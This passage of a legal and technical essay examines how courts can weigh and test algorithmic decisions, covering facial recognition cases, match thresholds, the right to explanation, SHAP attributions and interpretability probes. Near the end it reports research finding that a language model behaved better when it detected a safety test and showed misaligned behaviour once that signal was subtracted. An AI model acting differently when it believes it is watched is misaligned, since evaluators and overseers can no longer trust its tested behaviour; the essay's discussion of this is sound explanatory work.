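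The police did not stop Mr Bridges at either of the two deployments he complained about, and the system would have deleted his facial data almost at once. The lower court found the interference proportionate. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the judges should have weighed the effect on everyone the cameras scanned. The Court of Appeal disagreed because he had complained about the effect on himself. It said that counting everybody might be right in a challenge to a general policy, but his case was not such a challenge (paragraph 140). It added that the effect on each other person in his position was negligible, and that balancing was "not a question of simple multiplication" (paragraph 143).

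This second reason is hard to accept as a general rule. Police forces add up their arrests, and benefits agencies add up the money they recover. If a court counts these total gains but not the total burdens, almost any scheme will look proportionate once it is large enough. But the judges were discussing people whom the cameras scanned without their data being kept. They did not say that a wrongful stop was negligible, or that a thousand wrongful stops weigh no more than one. A family whose bank statements a caseworker has read is much closer to the person stopped in the street, so paragraph 143 should give the benefits agency little help.

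Mr Bridges did win on the clarity of the policy, a related data protection assessment and equality. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. South Wales Police relied on a review of 290 alerts over about a year by one of its officers, PC Dominic Edgell.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 188 | 102 |
| Correct | 64 | 18 |
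| False | 124 | 84 |
| Precision | 34% | 18% |

PC Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias, although the software's precision for women was about half its precision for men. The gap may have explanations other than bias. Many of the false alerts for women involved just two people on the watchlists whose features were so generic that they matched many faces (the software's supplier calls such a person a "lamb"). Precision for women would also be lower if the watchlists contained few women, even if the software were equally accurate for both sexes, for the same reason that a benefits model is less precise when overpayments are rare.

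He classed the people in 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones as "white north European". That leaves about two correct and three false alerts for everyone else, far too few for a comparison.

The Court of Appeal objected that PC Edgell did not know the sex or ethnicity of the people who had walked past without triggering an alert (191). If 100,000 people passed the cameras and 1,000 were not white, three false alerts in that group would be a rate of 0.3%, compared with about 0.2% for white people. If 10,000 were not white, the rate would be 0.03%, compared with about 0.23%. The same alerts would support opposite conclusions about bias. The police could not recover the missing figures because the system had deleted the faces to protect people's privacy. The judges accepted this, but said the software might still have a built-in bias and needed testing.

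The supplier would not release details of its training data, which it called commercially sensitive. Its witness said that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Mr Bridges, replied that nobody could rule out bias on that basis. The judges held, without choosing between the two witnesses, that the police had never tried to satisfy themselves, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software had no unacceptable bias (199). The supplier's secrecy might be understandable, but the police could not delegate their duty. They also could not rely on officers to check each match, because people make mistakes too when they identify strangers (185).

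The court did not find the software biased, and Mr Bridges had not alleged that it was. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, welcomed the judgment as guidance on whether the government or the affected person must test a public algorithm for discrimination. Under this duty at least, the government must. The claimant in *Ewert* similarly won on the statutory duty and lost on equality. Claimants who cannot see inside a system have a much better chance if the law obliges the authority to investigate it.

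Both experts in *Bridges* discussed the training data, but the police could have learned more from a direct test. The balance of faces in the training data does not establish whether the software's errors are balanced across groups. A tester can measure this without seeing the training data by running the faces of known people through the software and counting the mistakes for each group.

### Thompson and Carlo and the question nobody argued

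London's Metropolitan Police commissioned a test of this kind from the National Physical Laboratory, which completed it in March 2023 using footage from real deployments. Holgate and Farbey (2026) summarised the results in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. The software falsely matched about one face in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. A police witness told the court that the test had found no statistically significant differences by sex or race. The judges did not see the text of the report, and the claimants did not challenge the witness's description (136 and 137).

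"No statistically significant difference" can simply mean that a test was too small to detect one. If facial recognition software falsely matches one white face in 6,000 and one Black face in 3,000, a tester would need roughly 140,000 faces from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A court relying on such a finding should ask for the number of false matches in each group and how large a difference the test could have missed.

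Live results were better than the laboratory's. Between January and early September 2024, there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of alerts were false. None of the 453 alerts from then until the end of the year was false. In 2025 there were 12 false alerts up to 10 October, and in four of those cases the police did not approach the person (139). Twelve false alerts are too few to show whether errors fall evenly on different groups.

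Even if the software is equally accurate for everyone, its errors can burden one group more than another. Suppose the police put most of their cameras in areas where many Black people live. A Black Londoner who passes the cameras three times as often as a white Londoner is three times as likely to suffer a false match. No test of the software can show this, so the court would need a record of where the police put the cameras and who walked past them.

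Mr Thompson raised this concern in his witness statement. His barrister also submitted that the policy might lead to disproportionate use of the cameras in areas where ethnic minorities live. Holgate and Farbey accepted that a discriminatory effect could make the policy unlawful, but found the point "no more than faintly asserted" and the submissions too limited to act on (210). The claimants had not made the equality duty argument that succeeded in *Bridges* (145).

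Because they had not argued proportionality either (15), the court did not weigh the results against the scanning, but it had some relevant figures. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened, had analysed 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. The police scanned about 1.7 million faces against watchlists that averaged 15,537 people, and on average identified 0.06% of the list. That is about nine people per deployment, or one for every 1,400 faces scanned. How much nine identifications matter depends on what the people were wanted for, which could be rape or missing a court date for shoplifting. The court also did not have to consider whether the police could have done nearly as well with a shorter list.

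In the laboratory's test, a watchlist ten times as long produced about ten times as many false matches, because every extra name is another person for whom the software can mistake a passer-by. In paragraph 223 of the judgment, Holgate and Farbey reasoned that once a watchlist can locate some people, adding other names involves no more intrusion on innocent people. That is true of the scanning, but a longer list also causes more innocent people to be falsely matched. If the claimants had argued necessity, the police would have had to explain why they needed 15,000 names.

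The court never ruled on the stop near London Bridge, so no judge has weighed what happened to Mr Thompson against what the deployment achieved. His original claim concerned the policy in force at the time. He withdrew it after the police replaced that policy, under an agreement that included a payment to him (27).

The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* quotes the Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, as saying that the technology "works". That may be true, but the judges did not decide whether long watchlists are an effective way to police (223).

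Regulators can investigate accuracy and bias without waiting for a party to plead them, but they also depend on what the police tell them. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner at Britain's data protection regulator said that, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, the regulator had only just learned of historical bias in a different algorithm, which forces across the UK use to search stored images. The regulator has since audited five forces. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance with data protection law was inconsistent and that record-keeping needed urgent attention. The forces accepted all 107 recommendations at least in part, according to Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear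 senior oversight for staff*. Better records would also help a court, which cannot count unrecorded wrongful stops.

### Moving the match threshold

Facial recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. The supplier usually suggests a threshold, but the police can generally change it. If they lower it, the software finds more people on the watchlist but also wrongly flags more passers-by. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 50 of them are on the watchlist.

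| Threshold | Wanted people matched | Wanted people missed | Other people falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 46 | 4 | 60 |
| 0.60 | 43 | 7 | 12 |
| 0.64 | 38 | 12 | 2 |

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 results in ten fewer people being falsely matched and five more wanted people being missed. The software is the same in every row. An authority that tells a court only that its false-match rate is very low may simply have set a high threshold, while one that reports only how many people the police caught may have set a low one.

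The Metropolitan Police set the threshold at 0.60 until June 2024, 0.62 for part of July and 0.64 afterwards. The fall in false alerts fits that change, though the force also adopted a new policy in September. Finding no false alerts out of 453 is consistent with a true share of up to about 0.7%, so the dozen in 2025 don't necessarily mean that anything had gone wrong. The evidence that Holgate and Farbey recorded does not include how many wanted people the cameras missed at each threshold. A court would need those numbers for balancing, because raising the threshold to reduce false alerts also reduces the benefit.

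The same threshold can also produce different error rates for different groups. If the software scores pairs of unrelated women 0.02 higher than pairs of unrelated men, a threshold of 0.60 gives women the same false match rate that 0.58 would give men. Error rates that are equal across groups at 0.60 may differ at 0.56 or 0.64. The court should see the rates of false matches and missed matches for each group at several thresholds, including the one in use on the day of the decision.

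### The price of a wrongful check

The benefits agency faces the same trade-off when it sets its cut-off. With the current cut-off, it finds 340 more overpayments than it would with the higher one considered earlier, but it also checks 2,160 more correctly paid families. If each overpayment it finds is worth €1,500 after staff costs, the agency gains €510,000, or about €236 for each additional correctly paid family it checks.

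This figure is more useful to a judge than a total because it describes the agency's choice between two cut-offs. The judge must still decide whether that choice was right, and two judges who accept every number in the agency's evidence could disagree. A return of €236 may seem fair for sending someone a letter asking for a payslip, but shocking for leaving them without benefits for six weeks.

People with very little money will often accept less compensation for a wrongful check than people who are comfortable. If a court measured the harm by asking families how much they would accept, as an economist might, it would treat the state's intrusions on the poor as the least harmful.

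## Explaining one person's decision

A lone mother could not learn from average error rates why the benefits agency picked her household. She needs an individual explanation to contest the check, and a judge who relies on that explanation needs to know whether it is true. The main European ruling on what such an explanation must contain arose from a case about a phone contract.

### The refused phone contract

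A mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a credit-scoring company, had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes how hard it was for her to find out why.

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK this information. D&B challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more, but the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in October 2019. D&B had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The court held that this was not enough for her to understand how D&B had arrived at the score. The ruling became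 final, but D&B disclosed nothing further. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done enough.

CK challenged the city's decision. The Vienna Administrative Court had to specify what D&B must hand over, so it appointed an expert. The expert considered the minimum to be the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula for the score, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value (paragraph 24). The expert also thought D&B should provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information (paragraph 25).

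The Vienna judges had good reason to want to check what D&B had told CK. According to that information, her credit standing was very good, yet the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month (27). Perhaps D&B had sent the phone operator a different assessment from the one it showed her. The judges saw clear signs that D&B had given CK false information, and pointed out that a right to information is useless if a company can give false answers (29).

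### What the Court required

The CJEU held that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result (57). D&B must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form (58). A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this duty, because she could not be expected to follow either (59). The complexity of the system does not excuse D&B from explaining (61).

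In paragraph 62, the Court suggested that, for profiling like D&B's, the Vienna judges could accept as sufficient a simpler explanation that tells CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the judges establish that the result of the actual profiling differed from the score D&B gave her, D&B must also explain why (paragraph 65).

A company that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data has to give the protected material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see (74 and 76). Disclosure is therefore court-only at first. Austria had a rule that normally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the Court held that a state cannot fix the outcome in advance (75).

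The GDPR binds public authorities as well as private companies like D&B, so the lone mother could use the same right to gather evidence for a proportionality claim if the decision about her counts as fully automated. The agency would say that its caseworkers decide, but the Court held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that a score can itself be a decision if whoever receives it draws strongly on it.

### Contesting a result and verifying it

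Before the Court ruled, its Advocate General, an independent adviser, proposed a stricter test in an opinion published on BAILII. The information would have to be complete enough for CK to verify its accuracy and to check for a consistent causal link between D&B's method and the result (71). The Court did not repeat this test. It requires the explanation to describe what D&B actually did, but does not give CK the means to check whether the description is true.

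Suppose D&B had told CK that it would have approved her if she had lived at her address for two more years. She could understand this and perhaps produce an old lease. But she would understand it just as easily if D&B had made it up. An explanation short enough for the person affected to follow usually leaves out what a judge would need to test it.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the benefits agency selected the lone mother because she scored 62 against a cut-off of 55. Its model adds up points, and it gave her 20 for a late income declaration, 18 for changes in income, 14 for a change in rent and 10 for being a lone parent. The expert's list would then look like this.

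| Item on the expert's list | In the mother's case | What someone can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | One late declaration, three income changes, one rent change, no partner | Whether the facts are right |
| Formula | Add the points and select households above 55 | Whether the points lead to the result |
| Value of each factor | 20, 18, 14 and 10 | Whether they add up to 62 |
| Intervals | One or two income changes earn 9 points, three or more earn 18 | Whether she received the right number of points |
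| Other scores from the same period | Anonymised facts and scores for other households | Whether the agency treated everyone by the same rule |

The first row is probably the most useful to the mother. If she can prove that she sent the declaration on time, her score falls to 42 and the agency had no reason to check her. The judge needs the other rows to check whether the agency's account is consistent. The table cannot prove that the agency ran this model on the day, so that has to be verified another way. It also omits the share of households with scores around 62 that turned out to be overpaid, which the judge needs for balancing.

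The judge may have trouble getting the formula. The duty to hand over secrets covers information that the company owes to the person. A company could argue that a formula is not an intelligible explanation, so it doesn't owe the person the formula and need not show it to the judge. The Advocate General gave this argument some support by saying that people have no right to the algorithm itself, so conflicts with trade secrets should be rare (80). But the Court said only that a formula alone is not a sufficient explanation. A judge can hardly decide whether an explanation describes the procedure "actually applied" without seeing the procedure.

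### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation, which also covers decisions where a human makes the final choice. It applies when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The benefits agency would have to tell the mother that her score put her on the list and what the caseworker then did. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR comes first.

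Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, but it may have little effect yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act published by the EU in July 2026, postpones the main rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, policing and access to essential services to 2 December 2027. The postponed rules include the one that classifies a system as high-risk, but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Until December 2027, an agency could therefore reply to a request by saying that the law does not yet class its system as high-risk.

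Agencies with older systems may have longer to comply. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the Act covers a high-risk system that was in use before the rules start only once its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hand-written scorecard may never fall under Article 86, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The mother would then have to rely on the GDPR or national law, even though a scorecard is the easiest kind of model for the agency to explain to her.

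### Choosing a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation states which change in a person's data would have changed the result. Paragraph 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes something very close to this. The mother was seven points over the cut-off, so she would not have been checked if any one of the four items had been removed.

| If the only difference had been | Her score would have been |
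|---|---|
| A declaration on time | 42 |
| No changes in income | 44 |
| No change in rent | 48 |
| A partner in the household | 52 |

All four statements are true, but which counterfactual the agency gives her can determine whether anyone notices the possible discrimination. If the agency tells her that it would have left her alone had she declared her income on time, she may accept that and blame herself, whereas she may call a lawyer if she learns that it would have left a couple with the same file alone.

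Two sensible rules for choosing an explanation would give different answers here. Software that removes one whole item at a time, and reports the smallest one whose removal changes the result, would report her family status, because losing those 10 points brings her below 55. Software limited to changes a person could make would report the declaration. The second rule is useful for advising claimants, who can do something about a deadline, but poor for detecting discrimination, because people mostly can't change their protected characteristics. More generally, a party with an interest in the outcome can choose or shape the explanation it gives.

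A court that suspects discrimination should therefore specify the counterfactual as the same household with only its family status changed, and ask the agency to calculate it for every lone parent it selected. Suppose 700 of the 2,000 selected lone parents scored between 56 and 65. The agency would not have selected any of them if they had a partner and their files were otherwise the same, so it has to justify the ten points for 700 families.

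Even this counterfactual may understate the effect of being a lone parent. If the mother's partner moved out in the spring, the separation could also be why her rent and income changed. Changing only her family status gives a score of 52, but if the couple had stayed together, she might have scored 20, for the late declaration. The score of 52 is the right comparison for a complaint of direct discrimination because it isolates how the model uses family status. The score of 20 is more relevant to indirect discrimination, but it depends on a guess about how her life would have gone. Error rates for all lone parents are better evidence of indirect discrimination.

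### Dividing the score among its inputs

Agencies and their experts often prefer a method that mentions every input. Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, giving each a share. The best-known version, SHAP, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payoff among people who earned it together. For a model with *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

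φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. To calculate v(S), the software gives the inputs in S the person's real values, fills in the rest from a baseline such as a typical household, and runs the model. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when input *i* switches from its baseline value to the real one. The first bracket weights these changes so that the result is their average over every order in which one could switch the inputs.

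For the mother's scorecard, the simplest baseline is a household with none of the four items. Adding the late declaration raises the score by 20 points whichever other items are already present, so its average contribution is 20. The method returns shares of 20, 18, 14 and 10, the same as the points on the scorecard. This works for any additive score, because no input changes how many points another input adds.

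The result still depends on whom the agency compares her with. In a linear score, an input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average in the comparison group (Thackshanaramana 2026, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*). One in five of the agency's households has a lone parent, so the average household receives two of the ten points, and the mother's share for family status is eight. If the agency compares her only with other lone parents, her share is zero. Both calculations are correct, but reporting only the zero would suggest that family status played no part in her selection.

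### Inputs that interact or overlap

Anyone who knows the baseline can work back to the points in an additive score, but not when the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a different model might give the mother the same 32 points for rent and income but score her declaration and her family status together.

| | Couple | Lone parent |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration on time | 0 | 0 |
| Late declaration | 10 | 30 |

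Her score is still 62. Starting from a couple that declared on time, the late declaration adds 10 points if it is changed first and 30 if it is changed second, so its share is the average, 20. Family status adds nothing if it is changed first and 20 if it is changed second, so its share is 10. These are the same shares as on the scorecard, so the attribution doesn't show that this model penalises a lone parent three times as heavily as a couple for the same missed deadline. The counterfactual does show it, because with a partner she would have scored 42 under this model, compared with 52 on the scorecard.

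The choice of baseline also matters more in the other model than on the scorecard. On the scorecard, lateness accounts for 20 points compared with any household that declared on time. In the other model, it accounts for 20 points if the baseline is a punctual couple, but 30 if it is a punctual lone parent. Whether the baseline household is a couple or a lone parent has nothing to do with deadlines, yet it affects how much of the mother's score the method assigns to her lateness.

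Correlated inputs cause a different problem, because the software has to fill in values for the facts it leaves out. Suppose a model gives 14 points for a rent change and ignores family status, and 40% of lone parents had a rent change, compared with 10% of other households. One version of SHAP fills in the missing facts from the whole population and correctly gives family status a share of zero. Another fills them in from households that match the person on the facts it has kept. Since lone parents are more likely to have had a rent change, this version gives a lone parent's family status about 1.7 points, even though the model never uses it. *GRANITE* (2026) notes more generally that dependence between inputs can produce disagreement between explanations even without interactions.

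The first version is better if the court wants faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. The second is less faithful, but it suggests that rent changes may be a proxy, an input that stands in for a characteristic the model does not use. An expert who submits attributions should say which version produced them and what the baseline was. These settings also matter for other kinds of data. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, notes that the choice of baseline can strongly shape an explanation.

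### How much attributions disagree

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four benchmarks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the inputs in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. If two experts used different methods on the mother's file, they could easily give the judge different accounts of which inputs mattered most.

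The newer paper argues that many such disagreements are unsurprising because the methods calculate different quantities. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, and then comparing their assumptions. This would be a good order for a judge to impose on opposing experts. If the disagreement disappears once the experts use the same baseline, neither made a mistake, and the judge can ask which baseline fits the legal complaint.

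Some limits remain however carefully the experts work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also cites an earlier proof that no attribution method can be linear, distribute the whole output, and meet a certain standard of faithfulness. (A linear method gives the sum of two models the sum of their attributions.) SHAP has the first two properties, so it cannot meet the third. The two models that gave the mother identical shares are a small example of how it can lose faithfulness.

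Thackshanaramana kept the explanation method largely fixed, trained five models on each of 24 datasets, and compared them only on cases where all five made the same yes-or-no prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between two models, the rank correlation of their attributions was below 0.5, and in 76.8% the models differed on at least one of the three most important inputs. On a census dataset about income, sex was among the top three for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, but not for a model built from many decision trees. An auditor checking the top three inputs for signs of sex discrimination would have found one only in the logistic regression's explanation.

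The exact figures call for some caution because Thackshanaramana used one version of SHAP for the tree models and another for logistic regression, which may have added to the disagreement between them. Tree models agreed with each other more than with logistic regression, by 0.261 on the correlation scale. That gap shrank to 0.078 in a repeat on five datasets with LIME, another attribution method. Thackshanaramana attributes the drop to LIME's own simplifications, but the choice of SHAP version could also explain part of the original gap.

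Two models can reach the same decision for different reasons, even if each model's explanation is accurate. This matters when an agency withholds its model and an expert builds a substitute from past decisions. Even if the substitute reaches the same decision about the mother as the agency's model, the judge should not assume that both relied on the same facts.

Retraining can also change an explanation. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of inputs by overall importance can be at once faithful to the model, stable (unchanged by retraining) and complete (every input ranked, without ties). A computer has checked the proof. If two inputs carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run a model that relies more on the second. A faithful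 ranking without ties must then order the two inputs differently for each model, so it cannot be stable.

One study found unstable rankings of factors in 68% of 77 public datasets. In its example, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 retrainings, each can rank as the main factor about half the time, so a lender could give a rejected applicant a different main reason depending on a random number used in training.

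Thackshanaramana, by contrast, reports that one type of tree model gave identical attributions after retraining with a different random seed. The study probably used the software's default settings, under which that type of model uses little or no randomness, so every run would have produced the same model. The result therefore gives an agency that retrains on new data no reason to expect stable attributions.

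Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between inputs that the data cannot separate. This is sensible for an analyst who wants to know which facts about families predict overpayment. It is less useful to the mother, because only one model scored her and the average may not describe that model. If the agency has kept the version it used, a court reviewing her case does not need attributions that stay the same across retrained models. If the agency claims that family status is unimportant to its model in general, it should show that this remains true after retraining.

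### Whether explanations help people find mistakes

The mother and the caseworker need explanations that help them notice errors, and a faithful explanation doesn't necessarily do so. In experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than those who could not, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

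That result counts against the assumption that more transparency leads to better review, but estimating apartment prices is very different from reviewing a benefits file. A person knows things about her own life that no participant knew about the apartments. If Michigan's agency had told a worker that MiDAS, by averaging her wages, had counted her as earning $600 in a week when she had no job, she could have corrected the error at once. An explanation that lists the facts used is likely to help the people those facts describe, but it is much less certain that a list of attributions helps a caseworker.

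Douglas (2025) worries in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* that explanations added after the fact can create misplaced trust. The benefits agency could test this on its own staff. It could put a wrong declaration date into 80 closed files, mix them with several hundred correct ones, and randomly split its caseworkers into two halves. Each half would review the full set, but only one would receive the explanation. If those with the explanation caught 48 of the 80 errors and the others caught 32, the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. The agency should also count how often each half rejected correct entries, because staff who distrust every entry will also catch many errors. An agency that relies on human review as a safeguard should be able to show a court a result like this.

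### Models that people can read

Much of the difficulty with attribution comes from having to explain a model that nobody can follow. A model is interpretable by design if a person can follow its calculation directly, as with a short scorecard or a small decision tree. Douglas would limit fully automated decisions to such models, arguing that explanations of opaque ones are only approximations and may be wrong.

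The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Douglas accepts that there is a trade-off but gives no figures. In Thackshanaramana's study, logistic regression averaged 79.2% accuracy across the datasets, against 81.8% to 82.7% for the tree-based models. This difference is modest, but it is an average, and the study did not tune the models. Accuracy is also a bad measure for the benefits agency, because a model that never selected anyone could be 97% accurate. The agency has to count the overpayments each model finds in the agency's own files, as in any other comparison of alternatives.

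A linear or additive model is not necessarily readable. One of the datasets had 856 inputs, and the mother would learn very little from a list of 856 weights. She also needs to understand the inputs. "Late declaration" is clear, but an input that combines 24 facts about two people's work history is not, even if it has a single weight. A readable model may also perform poorly, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check.

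A readable model has a legal advantage that an agency should count when it compares alternatives. The Court of Justice objected to "complex" formulas, and four items that add up to 62 are not complex. The agency could send the mother and the judge the same page. She could use it to contest the late declaration, the judge could redo the sum, and neither would need an expert to choose a baseline.

Suppose the agency replaced this scorecard with a neural network and found 940 overpayments a year instead of 900. At the necessity step, the agency would argue that the scorecard is less effective. But the network would impose a burden that the scorecard did not, because 5,000 families a year could no longer work out for themselves whether the agency had scored them correctly. A court that ignored this burden would treat the two models as equally intrusive whenever they used the same data. If the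 court does count the burden, the agency has to explain why 40 more overpayments a year justify it, and its case will be weaker if it never tried to improve the scorecard.

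## Using the internals of neural networks as evidence

Nobody can check a large language model by hand the way they could check a four-item scorecard. Such a model is a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Suppose the benefits agency uses one to read each household's whole file, including letters and caseworkers' notes, and produce a score. If a family's lawyer asks for the weights, the agency can hand over billions of numbers, but none of them is the number of points for being a lone parent.

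The model turns the text into long lists of numbers, which dozens of layers recalculate in turn until the last layer produces the answer. The numbers it computes for a particular file are called activations. Unlike feature attribution, the methods below examine what happens between the input and the output. Researchers can record the activations at any layer, or change them and let the model continue from there. An agency that rents a model over the internet usually can't do either without the supplier's help.

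### Did the model use ethnicity?

The agency's files do not state anyone's ethnicity, but they contain names, places of birth and letters in other languages. A claimant from an ethnic minority suspects that the model selected him because of his background. An expert obtains the files of 2,000 claimants who gave their ethnicity in a survey, half of them from the minority. The expert's results below are invented for illustration.

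| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict ethnicity from the model's activations | Right for 91% of claimants |
| Predict ethnicity from names alone | Right for 89% of claimants |
| Change the activations linked to ethnicity in the 1,000 minority files | The model selects 54 households instead of 80 |
| Change the names in those 1,000 files | The model selects 62 households instead of 80 |

The expert obtained the first result with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from the activations. Using 1,500 of the files, software found a weight for each number in the activations, so that the weighted sum was high for minority claimants and low for the others. The expert then tested the probe on the remaining 500 files, and it was right for 91% of them. Guessing would be right half the time, so the result shows that the activations contain information about ethnicity.

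The probe does not show that the model used the information. A caseworker may notice the origin of a claimant's name and ignore it, and a model can likewise represent a fact that does not affect the score. The second result weakens the evidence further, because the same information can be predicted almost as well from the names alone. The probe is more relevant to how far the system intrudes into private life, since it suggests that the model derives a sensitive fact that the agency never asked for. The probe's error rate is easy to measure if the claimants in the survey resemble the rest.

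A probe that fails to find information proves less than one that succeeds, because the information may be in another layer or in a pattern that a weighted sum cannot capture. A judge should also be careful if the agency claims to have trained the model to forget ethnicity. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that developers had trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

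A model can contain information that it does not use for a particular answer. In an example from *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the language model Claude, asked a model for the color of grass. Two internal signals were active, and both seemed to be about green. Suppressing the first made no difference, but suppressing the second changed the answer from green to red. When the researchers instead asked for the code that computers use for green, suppressing the first signal made the model give the code for blue. An ethnicity signal could similarly change the decision in one file but not in another, so the expert needs to test many files, including the claimant's own.

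Suppressing a signal is one intervention, and the third row of the table reports another. The expert calculated the average difference between the activations of minority and majority claimants, then shifted the activations for each minority file by that amount and let the remaining layers finish the calculation, without changing the file. The number of households selected fell by 26, to 54. As a control, the expert should also make shifts of the same size in random directions. If these leave the number selected between 77 and 83, the disturbance alone probably did not cause the fall.

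This is much stronger evidence than the probe because it tests whether the signal affects the result, which is what a court needs to know in a discrimination claim. But the expert may have changed more than ethnicity. If the minority claimants in the sample are also poorer, the average difference between the groups also reflects poverty, so the shift removes some of that signal too.

Interventions have no general error rate, and they can fail even when researchers have identified the right signal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports good evidence that Claude was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit", but editing the plan to "mouse" worked only about half the time. An agency therefore can't prove that its model ignores ethnicity by reporting one intervention that changed nothing.

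Finding the right signal is also difficult. The Anthropic researchers gave a recent Claude model ten groups of three to five similar-looking signals. In each group, only one signal affected the answer to a given question, and Claude had to rank the signals to find it. On the researchers' scale, 0 means the right signal always came first, and a random order would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw the texts that activated each signal most strongly, and 0.355 with the most helpful information the researchers tried. An expert who labels a signal "ethnicity" after looking at what activates it has therefore learned very little about whether it affected the decision.

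### Changing the input instead

The last test in the table needs no access to the model's internals. The expert replaced the names in the minority files with names common in the majority. Language models can give different answers to the same text, so the expert ran both versions of each file five times and counted only differences that persisted. With the new names, the model dropped 24 households and added six. If a changed result were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 700 tries.

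This is the same kind of test as changing only the lone mother's family status on the scorecard. An expert would need only permission to submit files and could finish it in a day or two, and a judge can understand the result without knowing what an activation is. In most cases a court should ask for this test before asking for anything about the model's internals.

Its weakness is that it covers only the clues the expert thought to change. A file with a new name may still contain a foreign place of birth and a letter in Arabic. That could explain why the intervention reduced the number selected by 26 while the new names reduced it by only 18, although the intervention may also have removed some of the effect of poverty. The expert can test this by changing the birthplaces and letters as well. If the number selected then falls to about 54, the birthplaces and letters are the more likely explanation.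 Names also suggest age and social class, so the expert should use several names from each group.

The files should be real where possible, because a language model may detect signs of a test and behave better than it would in use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from a research team at Google DeepMind, discusses certain safety tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior. After researchers subtracted the model's internal signal for being tested, it showed such behavior in roughly 8% of cases.

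None of these tests helps the judge assess necessity. Even if they all showed that the model ignores ethnicity, the judge would not know whether the four-item scorecard would have found almost as many overpayments.

### Neurons, features and circuits

An intervention can show that ethnicity affects the score without showing how. To find out how, researchers divide the network into parts and look for the ones that produce a particular behavior. They usually start with neurons, units that each combine their inputs into one number and pass it on. A set of parts that together produce the behavior is called a circuit.

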